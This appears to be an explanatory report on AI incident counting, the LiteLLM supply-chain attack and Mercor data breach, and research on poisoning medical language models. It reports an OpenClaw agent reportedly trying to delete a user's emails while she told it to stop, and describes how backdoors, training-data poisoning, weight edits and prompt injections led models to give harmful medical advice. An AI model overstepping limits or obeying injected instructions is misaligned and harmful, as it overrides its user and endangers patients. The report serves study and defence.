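For example, in May 2026 a user of the social network X reportedly sent a message in Morse code to a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok, and the bot transferred $200,000 in digital tokens. The bot was already in service, so the timing is post-deployment. The user presumably wanted the money, so the outcome was intentional. The entity is harder to decide, because the user wrote the message but the bot made the transfer. "Human" seems the better answer, since the bot would not have made the transfer unprompted.

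The result, "human, intentional, post-deployment", also fits the trolls on TikTok and most deepfake frauds. But the trolls used moderation software that worked as its developer intended, while the sender of the Morse message apparently took control of somebody else's bot. To separate misuse from compromise, the taxonomy would need a fourth question about whether the system still worked as intended.

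Slattery and colleagues designed the questions for another purpose, which was to organise 1,612 risks that they had extracted from 65 earlier classifications. The AI Incident Database has since applied them to 988 incidents, using labels that software assigned:

| Question | Answers for 988 incidents |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 699; human 281; other 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional 560; intentional 416; other 12 |
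| Timing | After deployment 958; before deployment 22; other 8 |

AI systems did not necessarily act alone in the 71% of incidents that list "AI" as the cause. At least 127 of those incidents were intentional, since there were 416 intentional incidents in total and only 281 incidents list "human" as the cause and eight list "other". They were probably labelled "AI" because the definition counts generating harmful content as an action by the AI. A fraud with a cloned voice could then be attributed to the AI, even though a criminal planned it and took the money.

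The figures on timing also depend on the source. Among the risks in the literature, 62% arise after deployment and 13% before it. Among the incidents, 97% arise after deployment, as expected, since reporters can seldom see a system before it is deployed.

A related project at MIT uses a language model to label the same database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test in which two expert reviewers and eight models classified ten incidents. The causal taxonomy was the easiest part, and every model comfortably matched the level of agreement between the two experts. On the severity of harm, the experts' agreement with each other was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Four of the models agreed with the experts less often than chance would predict when assigning risk levels under the European Union's AI Act.

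The team then rewrote the instructions, and the model Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level throughout. But the team improved and tested the instructions on the same ten incidents, which inflates the result, and it plans to hold back other incidents for later checks. The test is mildly reassuring about the causal labels, but it can't show that two careful people would agree on the entity in a case like the Morse message.

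### What the counts leave out

All these totals depend on what reporters notice and what editors then look for. Hoffmann warns that the database contains too many incidents that grab attention or match a current debate. It also misses damage that builds up slowly, such as harm to pupils who rely too much on AI.

An editor's choice of what to search for can change the number of incidents recorded for a country. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, because reports about fake videos around its election led Atherton to search the local press for older cases. Atherton says that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs in a country. The search was still worthwhile, since few people outside Kosovo would otherwise have heard of these cases.

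Counts depend just as much on how an incident is defined. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically processes news to find AI incidents and hazards, and it listed about 17,629 of them in September 2026. One entry is a warning by China's minister of state security about threats from AI. The warning may well belong in a list of hazards, but it hurt nobody. Incidents have also fallen as a share of all AI news, according to the OECD, so a rising total can simply reflect the wider use of AI.

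Secrecy probably distorts the comparison between misuse and compromise more than anything else. A deepfake has to reach an audience to work, so outsiders see it. But when a company's chatbot leaks data, the company may be the only one that knows, and it has good reasons to keep quiet. Li and colleagues point out that AI developers have no duty and little incentive to publish the problems they find.

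In September 2026, Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* reported on investigations by AI companies, some involving government websites. Many of those incidents may be trivial, and the companies surely count differently from the AI Incident Database, but the gap between their totals suggests that much of the evidence stays inside the companies. Hoffmann wants governments to make incident reports compulsory and to require details of the AI system involved, which might also settle many of her 48 undecided cases. MITRE, an American research organisation, is developing a confidential repository for companies that would not report publicly.

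A single incident can also have several mechanisms. For example, a system may fail while its human supervisor is not watching. Hoffmann counts every mechanism she finds, so her totals do not add up to 200, while MIT's software assigns only one risk category to each incident. Two researchers could therefore publish different "leading causes" from the same records without either making a mistake.

The records are good evidence that a mechanism exists and of how it unfolds, but much weaker evidence of how often it operates. Finding 89 failures in a sample of 200 doesn't mean that AI failure causes 45% of the harm in the world, or that a hospital should spend 45% of its safety budget on preventing such failures.

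### Whether recorded compromises have grown

The AI Incident Database has grown since CSET's study. Booth (2026) reports in *TIME* that incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had more incidents than all of 2024. Atherton's roundup for August to October 2025 ends at incident 1253, and the next three roundups add 108, 109 and 148 incidents. By mid-November 2026 the database had grown by 46% in about a year, though some of the new entries describe events from several years earlier.

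Compromises make up a small part of the recorded incidents. In Atherton's roundup for February to April 2026, five of the 109 new incidents are grouped under cybersecurity and hostile uses of AI. At least two of the five are compromises, though Atherton describes the group as misuse rather than malfunction. In one, criminals reportedly planted malicious add-ons in a marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI agent, and stole credentials from people who installed them. In another, an autonomous agent from the firm CodeWall reportedly got into the database of Lilli, an in-house AI platform at the consultancy McKinsey. The other three include a bot that used OpenAI's service to spam websites and a case in which someone reportedly used a jailbroken Claude to help steal data from the Mexican government.

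From May to July, Atherton put 11 of the 148 incidents into a group that combines cybersecurity with agents that go wrong. At least three look like actual or attempted compromises. One is the Morse message. In another, someone hid instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labour court, apparently to influence an AI tool called Galileu. In a third, a Meta support bot reportedly enabled outsiders to take over well-known Instagram accounts. Other incidents in the group involved no attacker. For instance, an OpenClaw agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of an AI safety director at Meta while she was telling it to stop.

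That makes at least two compromises in one quarter and at least three in the next, too few to show a trend. These figures can't be compared directly with CSET's, because Atherton groups incidents by theme and may have placed some compromises under privacy or fraud. Unlike the experiments that made up most of the attacks in Hoffmann, several of these were incidents in which people reportedly lost money, credentials or accounts.

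Recorded misuse by hackers has grown much faster. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a website that tracks published reports of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI, lists 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI reportedly carried out part of the attack in 79 of the 2026 cases, compared with 13 in 2025 and none in 2024. The site rates the evidence for AI use as confirmed in 146 of its 289 cases, and only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers. Like the other collections, it includes only reported incidents. Security firms have also become keener to look for AI in attacks, so the true rise may be smaller, but it is hard to explain the increase from 0 to 79 attacks partly carried out by AI by that alone.

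Vulnerabilities in AI systems are also increasing. *AI vulnerabilities grew 10-fold in the first half of this year* (Gibson, 2026) cites figures from Kaspersky, which sells security software. But more people are now searching for such flaws, and a flaw that someone finds and fixes may never hurt anyone.

Security specialists remain more worried about compromise than incident counts suggest. In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published a new list of the ten greatest risks to applications built on language models. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, although it would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says few successful attacks reach a public database because companies work hard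 to block them.

OWASP's explanation is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely profited from prompt injection or if victims didn't report it. The reason matters to a company deciding what to protect. If OWASP is right, existing spending on defences is keeping the number of recorded cases low, and a company that cuts that spending because the count is low could soon suffer an attack.

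## The LiteLLM attack and the Mercor data breach

A March 2026 case shows how tampering with shared software, a kind of attack missing from Hoffmann's study, can harm people. The damage spread from a security tool to an AI library, then to a company valued at $10 billion, and then to more than 20,000 people, many of whom had probably never heard of either program.

### Why LiteLLM is a valuable target

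LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets a company use models from several AI providers without writing separate code for each. The company's software sends every request to LiteLLM in one format, and LiteLLM passes it on to the provider the company has chosen. FutureSearch, which runs an online research service, explains in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it used LiteLLM to balance the quality, speed and cost of different models.

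LiteLLM needs the company's API key for each AI provider it passes requests to. An API key is a long password that identifies a program to the provider, which bills the key's owner for the program's requests. One installation may therefore have keys to many AI services, often on a machine that also stores passwords for databases and cloud accounts.

People can also install LiteLLM without choosing it. Programmers build software out of packages that other people have written, and those packages depend on further packages, so installing one can bring in dozens. Some tools for building AI agents bring in LiteLLM this way. An attacker who alters LiteLLM can therefore reach both its direct users and the users of everything built on it. Supply-chain attacks spread so well because the attacker breaks in once, and the victims' computers then download the malicious code as a routine update.

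### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The attack began with Trivy, a scanner that checks software for security problems. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy automatically when testing and publishing each new version, and someone had tampered with it. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, conclude that the attackers used Trivy to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials.

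LiteLLM's developers blame three weaknesses in their own setup. Every step of the process ran in the same environment, so the Trivy scanner could reach material meant for other steps. The publishing credentials were always available in that environment. The developers also had not "pinned" Trivy, or fixed it to one known version, so a new release could run without being checked. The scanner did not need the publishing credentials, and if LiteLLM had kept them out of its reach, the tampering with Trivy would probably have done LiteLLM little harm.

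At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers download packages. They uploaded a second at 10:52. Both versions collected keys and passwords from the machines that installed them. The attackers had not changed LiteLLM's public source code, so a user who read it would have found nothing wrong.

FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI. The company used LiteLLM in its own product, but the malicious version came through an add-on for the code editor Cursor. The malware contained a mistake that crashed the machine, and an engineer traced the cause with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Without that mistake, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

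Warning other users was also difficult. Someone using the LiteLLM owner's account closed the public discussion of the attack, and hundreds of bots filled it with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the owner's account too. For some hours, users had reason to distrust the people they would expect to warn them.

### Disputed numbers

PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Figures of about three hours and roughly 119,000 downloads also circulate. LiteLLM told users to check anything they had installed between 10:39 and 16:00, when its team and PyPI had finished deleting the packages. Even that window may be too short for some users, because computers often keep copies of downloaded packages and can reinstall the malware from them. FutureSearch advised people to delete these copies.

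The number of downloads is a poor measure of the number of victims, because one company's automated systems may download the same package hundreds of times a day. Even a single download may expose the credentials for an entire business.

The people most at risk were those whose systems fetched the newest version automatically, and those who had LiteLLM only because another package included it, some of whom did not know they had it. LiteLLM's hosted service was safe, and so was its official ready-to-run package for companies, because that package pins the versions of its components.

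Estimates of how many organisations were affected also vary. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the malicious versions may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. Two weeks later, *FBI, Australian police arrest two cybercrime suspects* (Mullick, 2026) reported more than 1,000 compromised organisations. That smaller figure covers the whole campaign of TeamPCP, the group accused of the LiteLLM attack and several others. *Two Arrested in Australia Over TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that the group allegedly stole more than 500,000 credentials across the same campaign.

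These figures may all be roughly right, because they measure different things. Many organisations could have had keys stolen that nobody then used. Mercor also had a reason to say "thousands", since a company looks less careless as one of thousands of victims than as one of a few.

The two suspects are men from Perth, aged 21 and 23. Martin (2026) reports in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* that Australian police charged them on 26 August with a combined 14 offences and allege that both were "principal participants" who received payment in cryptocurrency.

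### What happened at Mercor

Mercor, a San Francisco startup, recruits experts in fields such as medicine, law and literature to produce training data for AI models. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. People who sign up may have to upload an identity document and complete a recorded video interview with an AI system.

Mercor wrote to the people affected on 25 June. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), which Massachusetts has published, confirms that an intruder got into some of Mercor's systems through the malicious version of LiteLLM between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. The notice describes LiteLLM as a "code scanning tool". That description fits Trivy, so a contractor trying to understand the breach would have looked at the wrong kind of program.

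The intruder's access began on the day of the malicious release, so Mercor had almost no time to prevent it. The next six days are harder to excuse, because FutureSearch had published its warning on 24 March and LiteLLM was telling affected users to replace every key and password immediately. Mercor says it "quickly detected and blocked" the intruder, but neither its notice nor its public update gives the date it replaced its credentials. That date would show whether a faster response could have kept the data safe.

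The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed on its website to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, The Record reported. How Lapsus$ got the data was unclear, and Security Magazine mentions speculation that the gang had begun working with TeamPCP. The hackers also released samples. According to Social Media Today, these included internal messages and videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI.

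Mercor set out its own findings in an update (Mercor, 2026) on the same day as the notice. They differ a good deal from the claims of hackers and plaintiffs, which The Next Web (2026) and others have collected:

| | Mercor's findings | Claims by hackers and plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | "A very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | More than 40,000 |
| Amount of data | No figure given | About four terabytes |
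| Contents | "Sensitive information", with details sent to each person | Social Security numbers, identity documents, interview videos, facial biometrics, screenshots of workers' computers, source code |
| Fraud | No evidence of any | Risk of identity theft |

The State of Indiana's *DB Year to Date Report 7 2026* (2026), a list of data breaches reported to the state, puts the total between the two, at 21,677 people, of whom 238 live in Indiana. That is about 0.4% of Mercor's experts and just over half of the plaintiffs' figure. The list does not specify whether the total includes people outside the United States, and leaving them out might explain part of the difference.

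The higher figure comes from a complaint that a contractor in Hawaii filed on 1 April, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. The intruder had left Mercor's systems at most two days earlier, and the investigation had barely begun. The state's figure is therefore the better estimate, though it could be too low. Mercor refers only to people who had "sensitive information affected" and does not define the term, so the count may leave out people who lost only an interview recording.

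### Who bore the damage

The contractors have the longest-lasting problem because they can't replace their faces or voices, whereas LiteLLM's users could replace a stolen key in minutes. If the hackers' claims are true, about three of the four terabytes consist of interview recordings and identity documents. Together, these would help a fraudster impersonate a contractor by copying their appearance, voice and documents.

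Mercor offered the people affected two years of free credit monitoring if they enrolled by 1 October. Monitoring can alert someone to a loan that a thief has taken out in their name, but it would do nothing about a fake video call. Mercor says it has no evidence of fraud, which is somewhat reassuring, but criminals could still use the recordings years after the monitoring ends.

Mercor emailed its contractors about the incident in early April but did not tell them until late June which of their data the intruder had taken. It says the review took time because it had to be accurate. In the meantime, the contractors had to decide whether to freeze their credit without that information.

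Some contractors probably also lost work. Meta paused all its projects with Mercor indefinitely, according to two sources quoted by WIRED in *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026). Mercor's model trainers are independent contractors, so those on Meta's projects presumably earned nothing from them during the pause. This indirect harm could reach people whose data the intruder never accessed.

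Mercor had to pay for an investigation, new security and the credit monitoring, and its relationship with Meta suffered. Meta has ended its work with Mercor, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, but Mercor wrote in June that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us". Both statements can be true only if Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab. By its own account, Mercor had recovered commercially within three months.

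Mercor's clients feared for their trade secrets, because AI developers guard their training methods closely and a supplier that serves several of them can learn something about each. Fortune mentioned unconfirmed reports that the intruder had obtained clients' datasets and information about secret projects, and WIRED reported that other leading labs were also reconsidering their work with Mercor. Mercor maintains that the effect on customers was "very limited", because many of them run the work on their own platforms. Outsiders can't easily check this, since a lab that had lost valuable secrets would have little reason to announce it.

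LiteLLM's maintainers were themselves victims of the attack that reached others through their software. They stopped all new releases until 30 March, replaced their credentials and accounts, and brought in Google's security firm Mandiant. They also checked 20 earlier versions for tampering, deleted about 6,000 old branches (parallel copies of the code that developers work on), and began recruiting a security engineer.

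### The lawsuits

Contractors started suing Mercor on 1 April, within a day or so of its first emails to them. HR Dive found at least four proposed class actions that month in the federal court for Northern California, all brought by independent contractors. By 23 April there were at least seven, PYMNTS reported in *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. The early cases accuse Mercor of negligence, breach of privacy, breach of an implied contract and unjust enrichment, according to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*.

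Later complaints go beyond the hack. The plaintiffs in one suit allege that Mercor collected background checks on applicants and shared them with partners in breach of federal rules, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Other plaintiffs claim that Mercor monitored contractors and used their interviews to train AI without properly telling them. Mercor calls the claims speculative and says it complies with the law.

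The count of seven cases dates from April, and courts may since have merged or dismissed some of them. The contractors may also have trouble staying in court. ClaimsHero, a law firm seeking clients among them, says Mercor's worker agreement sends disputes to private arbitration. If judges enforce that clause, contractors would probably have to bring their claims individually, and few people will do that over a leaked document that has not yet cost them money.

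The suits also show how responsibility narrows along a supply chain. Trivy, LiteLLM and Mercor could each have stopped the attack before it reached the contractors, but the contractors had an agreement only with Mercor. Liability law determines whether the makers of free software owe anything to people several steps down the chain.

### A second attack in October

LiteLLM was compromised again seven months later, this time after a mistake of its own. In May, someone at LiteLLM had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The developers removed the file but left the key valid. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes how an attacker used the key to obtain further credentials and how, on 21 October, LiteLLM's own release process published a malicious version.

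That version stayed on PyPI for about two hours. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they could run. If the attacker ran models on those accounts, this would be a hybrid case. When Martin's article appeared on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

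After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff announced plans to switch to short-lived credentials for publishing. The idea was sound, but it needed to cover more than publishing. If the master key had expired within days, a file exposed in May would have been useless in October.

### How far this was an AI harm

The OECD's monitor lists the March attack on LiteLLM as an AI incident, although nobody attacked a model. The models that LiteLLM connects to worked as before, and none of them harmed Mercor's contractors. According to the AI-generated explanation in the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), AI systems were "central to the events". The same entry also covers a separate leak of source code from Anthropic, and the OECD notes that such entries do not represent its official views.

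The LiteLLM attack was not AI harm by Hoffmann's definition, because no AI system's behaviour led to the damage. It was still a compromise, because LiteLLM is a component that AI systems depend on. Someone studying how models misbehave would learn nothing from the attack. A company that tested its models thoroughly but ignored the software around them would have had no protection against it.

Much of the attack chain could have happened with any popular library. Trivy is a general security tool with no special connection to AI. The malware took cloud credentials and database passwords as well as API keys, and it could have found them just as easily from a charting package. Later, an intruder copied personal records and a gang threatened to publish them, as also happens in ordinary data breaches such as the one at Ashley Madison.

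LiteLLM's store of AI keys made it a more attractive target than a charting package, but there is little sign that these keys mattered much in March. They mattered more in October, when the attacker looked for AI models to use. The rapid spread of AI tools also helped the malware spread. FutureSearch had not asked for LiteLLM in its code editor, and developers who try many new agents and add-ons will often be in the same position. Other kinds of software also bring in packages that nobody chose, so the difference is one of degree.

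AI made the most difference to what data Mercor held. An ordinary recruitment agency might keep CVs and copies of passports. Mercor had signed up nearly five million people because AI developers pay for expert knowledge, and it had video recordings of applicants because it used software to interview them in large numbers. Plaintiffs' lawyers emphasize these recordings, as in Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, which describes several terabytes of stolen information about candidates and contractors.

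Other AI companies hold similar documents from people who have never dealt with them. In November a former Uber driver sued Fireworks AI, a vendor that he says managed the cloud storage holding images of drivers' licences. He had given his licence to Uber to prove his identity. He alleges that an intruder used stolen credentials to reach the images in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026). These are only allegations, and a licence check needs no AI, but the driver's position resembles that of Mercor's contractors because he could decide whether to trust Uber with his licence but not which vendors Uber would trust with it.

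The safeguards that AI developers build into their models would not have helped in either case. Pinning software versions and using short-lived credentials would have made the LiteLLM attack harder. Mercor could have best protected the contractors by deleting each interview soon after deciding whether to hire the person. But if the plaintiffs are right that Mercor trained AI on the interviews, the company had a commercial reason to keep them.

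## Poisoned training data and medical advice

Mercor's contractors had their confidential records exposed, and after three months the company could tell them which ones. A loss of integrity can stay hidden much longer, because the system keeps running and gives wrong answers in the same tone as right ones. The AI Security Map identifies integrity as the property with the most influence over the others. If a system that gives medical advice loses its integrity, its wrong answers could injure someone.

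### False medicine in the training data

Language models learn from more text than anyone can check. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at NYU Langone Health, argues that this leaves the models vulnerable to inaccurate information. In January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues on his team published an experiment in *Nature Medicine* that simulated a data-poisoning attack. They replaced a small share of the tokens (words and word fragments) in a popular training dataset with false medical text.

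In one experiment, poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training tokens, or one in every 100,000, made a model more likely to write medically harmful text, as Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*. A US government summary of the experiment, AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), concludes that such models could compromise patient safety. The experiment did not test this directly, because it measured what models wrote and involved no patients.

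The poisoned models still did well on common benchmarks, the question sets developers use to compare models. Goh and colleagues point out that early medical benchmarks, such as MedQA and PubMedQA, consist of exam-style questions that mainly test recall. An attacker who plants falsehoods about one drug changes only the answers about that drug, and a benchmark may have no questions about it.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026) ran a well-controlled test of the same problem in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They trained one copy of a model on false statements about the spleen and another on true ones, then gave both 14,042 questions from a general benchmark. The poisoned copy scored only 0.2 percentage points lower than the other, a difference small enough to be chance. Both copies scored about eight points below the original model, so an evaluator who noticed the drop would reasonably have blamed the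 extra training.

An attacker who can alter a model doesn't need to poison its training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights. They tested the method on 1,025 such facts, and the model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. Hospitals often choose models they can download and run themselves, partly to protect patients' privacy, so they could install a tampered copy without knowing.

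Oermann's team proposed checking a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. Software looks up the medical claims in an answer and flags those the graph doesn't support. This could catch around 90% of the harmful content, according to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, a trade-press report. It should also work on false claims that nobody planted. But the check can examine only what an answer contains, so it is little help when the model has left out a warning. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of 1,100 tasks based on medical consultations, omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors that AI systems made.

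### What 250 documents can do

In a very large dataset, even 0.001% is a lot of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute therefore tested how many documents an attacker would need. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to create a backdoor, so that a model would write gibberish after a certain phrase but otherwise behave normally.

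One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough to compromise models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Adding clean data does not weaken this kind of attack, so a larger dataset offers less protection than many researchers had assumed.

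The result is much weaker evidence about medical advice. Anthropic calls the gibberish a denial-of-service attack, so it is closer to a loss of availability than to a hidden loss of integrity. A patient who receives a string of random words knows that something is wrong. A dangerous medical backdoor would have to produce fluent, plausible advice, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for more harmful behaviour or for larger models.

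Teaching a model to produce gibberish after a backdoor phrase is also easier than teaching it a false fact, because hardly anything else in the training data is likely to contradict the pairing. Accurate pages about a common drug would contradict a false claim about it, so the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs may well grow with the dataset.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training, so that a model would answer harmful requests when they included the trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the researchers raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, like those Mercor recruits, and an attacker could try to join them. There is less research on how practical that would be.

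Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first round of training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The best-known experiment in which backdoors survived safety training doesn't settle this, because the researchers didn't plant them in the first round. A different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training the model on clean text.

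### Attacks on what a model looks up

Many medical tools look up guidelines or web pages before they answer, so an attacker can plant false material in those sources without waiting for a developer to train a new model. For these tools, hidden instructions in a retrieved document are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data, according to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*.

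Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, gave 21 models 500 invented hospital cases. For each case, the model chose between an excerpt from a genuine guideline and a copy with one change, such as a wrong dose or a missing allergy warning. The models chose the altered copy in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions; random choice would have given 50%. They were especially bad at noticing missing drug warnings. The figures for each type of change are doubtful because they add up to 12,002 decisions rather than 10,500, but the overall figure does not depend on them.

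Models picked the first of the two excerpts about 73% of the time. They chose correctly in 82% of cases when the genuine guideline came first and 37% when it came second. In two-thirds of the wrong choices, the model described the excerpts as equivalent.

These figures are hard to apply to a hospital because a real system might find only the altered guideline, or it might also find several sources that contradict it. The experiment does suggest that a hospital shouldn't rely on the model to detect the tampering.

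Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, scripted 216 conversations between a patient and one of three small commercial models. In half of them, software added hidden instructions or invented evidence to the patient's message. The models recommended an unsafe treatment in 102 of these 108 manipulated conversations, compared with 4 of the other 108. When manipulated, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite always recommended thalidomide, a drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea, while Claude 3 Haiku always refused.

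The researchers then tried the thalidomide case on the leading models of October 2025. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four. Five attempts are too few to rank the models, but they show that a newer and larger model is not necessarily safe.

This version of the attack assumes malicious code in the patient's browser. An attacker with that much control could probably rewrite the chatbot's answer on the screen without attacking the model. The finding matters more for shared plug-ins and other software between patients and models, where one compromise could reach many people.

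### A disease that does not exist

False medical information planted as a test has already reached commercial chatbots. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly linked to screens. They published two blog posts and two papers about it on a site for unreviewed research. The papers were full of jokes, and at least one stated that it was made up, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

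By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing bixonimania as a real condition, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these responses answered questions about eyelid colour that did not mention the disease. The chatbots picked it up so quickly that at least some of them probably found the papers through a web search rather than learning about it in training.

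*'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India then cited the fake papers in an article in the medical journal *Cureus*, which later retracted it. Before the retraction, a chatbot that searched for the disease could have found a peer-reviewed article that treated it as real. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) describes users as misled, but telling someone that a made-up disease caused their sore eyes falls far short of injuring them.

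### From a wrong answer to a harmed patient

Several more things have to happen before poisoned training data hurts a patient. Researchers have measured some of these steps, but mostly with different models and different falsehoods, so nobody can multiply the figures to get an overall risk.

First, a developer has to release the model with the falsehood still in it. This step is still largely an assumption. Developers filter their training data and train their models further before release, and Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Bixonimania shows that planted text can get into a commercial product's answers, but not that a poisoned model would pass through a developer's whole process unchanged.

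Someone then has to ask about the subject that the poisoned data covers. More than 40 million people use ChatGPT for health information, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, but only some of them will ask about any one drug. If the attack relies on a backdoor, their question must also contain the trigger.

The falsehood also has to affect the advice. Patients usually describe their situation and ask what to do, rather than ask about a fact. Tian and Rizoiu tested this difference with a guessing game about capital cities. After training on false statements, eight models preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct questions. But when a player had to pick the capital from a model's yes-or-no answers, the player chose the false city only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. Other mistakes also increased, and some models that passed the direct test still led to worse choices.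 If medicine works the same way, which nobody has shown, direct questions could overstate or understate the danger.

In an experiment with 477 adults, a chatbot with a chatty, human style made people more confident in false health advice, according to *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Век. Checking the facts protected people, but only about half did so.

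A doctor or nurse might still catch the error, but someone who asks a chatbot at home has no clinician to check the answer. In a trial included in *First, do NOHARM*, physicians working with AI often left out valuable recommendations it had made. Doctors evidently don't copy everything an AI suggests, but that doesn't mean they would catch bad advice. Carew, who reviewed the poisoning experiment for other clinicians, uses AI tools to supplement traditional medical databases and stays critical of the AI's answers.

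Finally, the patient has to act on the advice. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet and read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace it. He ate sodium bromide instead of salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and spent three weeks in hospital. His bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

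As far as anyone knows, nobody had tampered with ChatGPT. The case shows that a person can believe an answer, act on it for months and become seriously ill before a doctor intervenes. It provides no evidence that an attacker could bring about the earlier steps.

None of the experiments or security analyses documents a patient hurt by deliberate poisoning of a medical AI system. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) describe eight possible attacks on hospitals in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, and label them projections, "not documented incidents". They also say 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI, but much of the evidence they list comes from laboratory tests on general collections of text and images.

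### Why such harm is hard to notice

The lack of known victims is less reassuring because nobody is in a position to find them. According to *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026), when a chatbot's health advice hurts someone, no record exists outside the company that runs it, users have no channel for reporting the harm, and independent researchers can't measure it.

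Hospitals keep better records, but they might still miss the pattern. Abtahi and colleagues imagine a radiology system that overlooks early lung cancer in certain groups of patients. Doctors might blame inequalities in healthcare, and the hospital might discover the cause only years later. Privacy laws also make hospitals reluctant to look for an attack by comparing many patients' records. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that discovery would commonly take 6 to 12 months, but they relied on expert judgement because they had no real cases to time.

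Ordinary mistakes provide a great deal of cover. Estimates of how often they occur vary because the studies define a bad answer differently:

- Physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions unsafe, in a study cited by *No-Harm-Jury* (2026).
- A fifth of the answers from five popular chatbots were "highly problematic" in a test described by Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*
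- In *First, do NOHARM*, following the AI's recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases.

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe and poisoning raises that to 11%. By a standard statistical calculation, an evaluator would have to rate nearly 15,000 answers from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Only the attacker knows which drug they chose to target. If the evaluator knew too, a few dozen questions might be enough.

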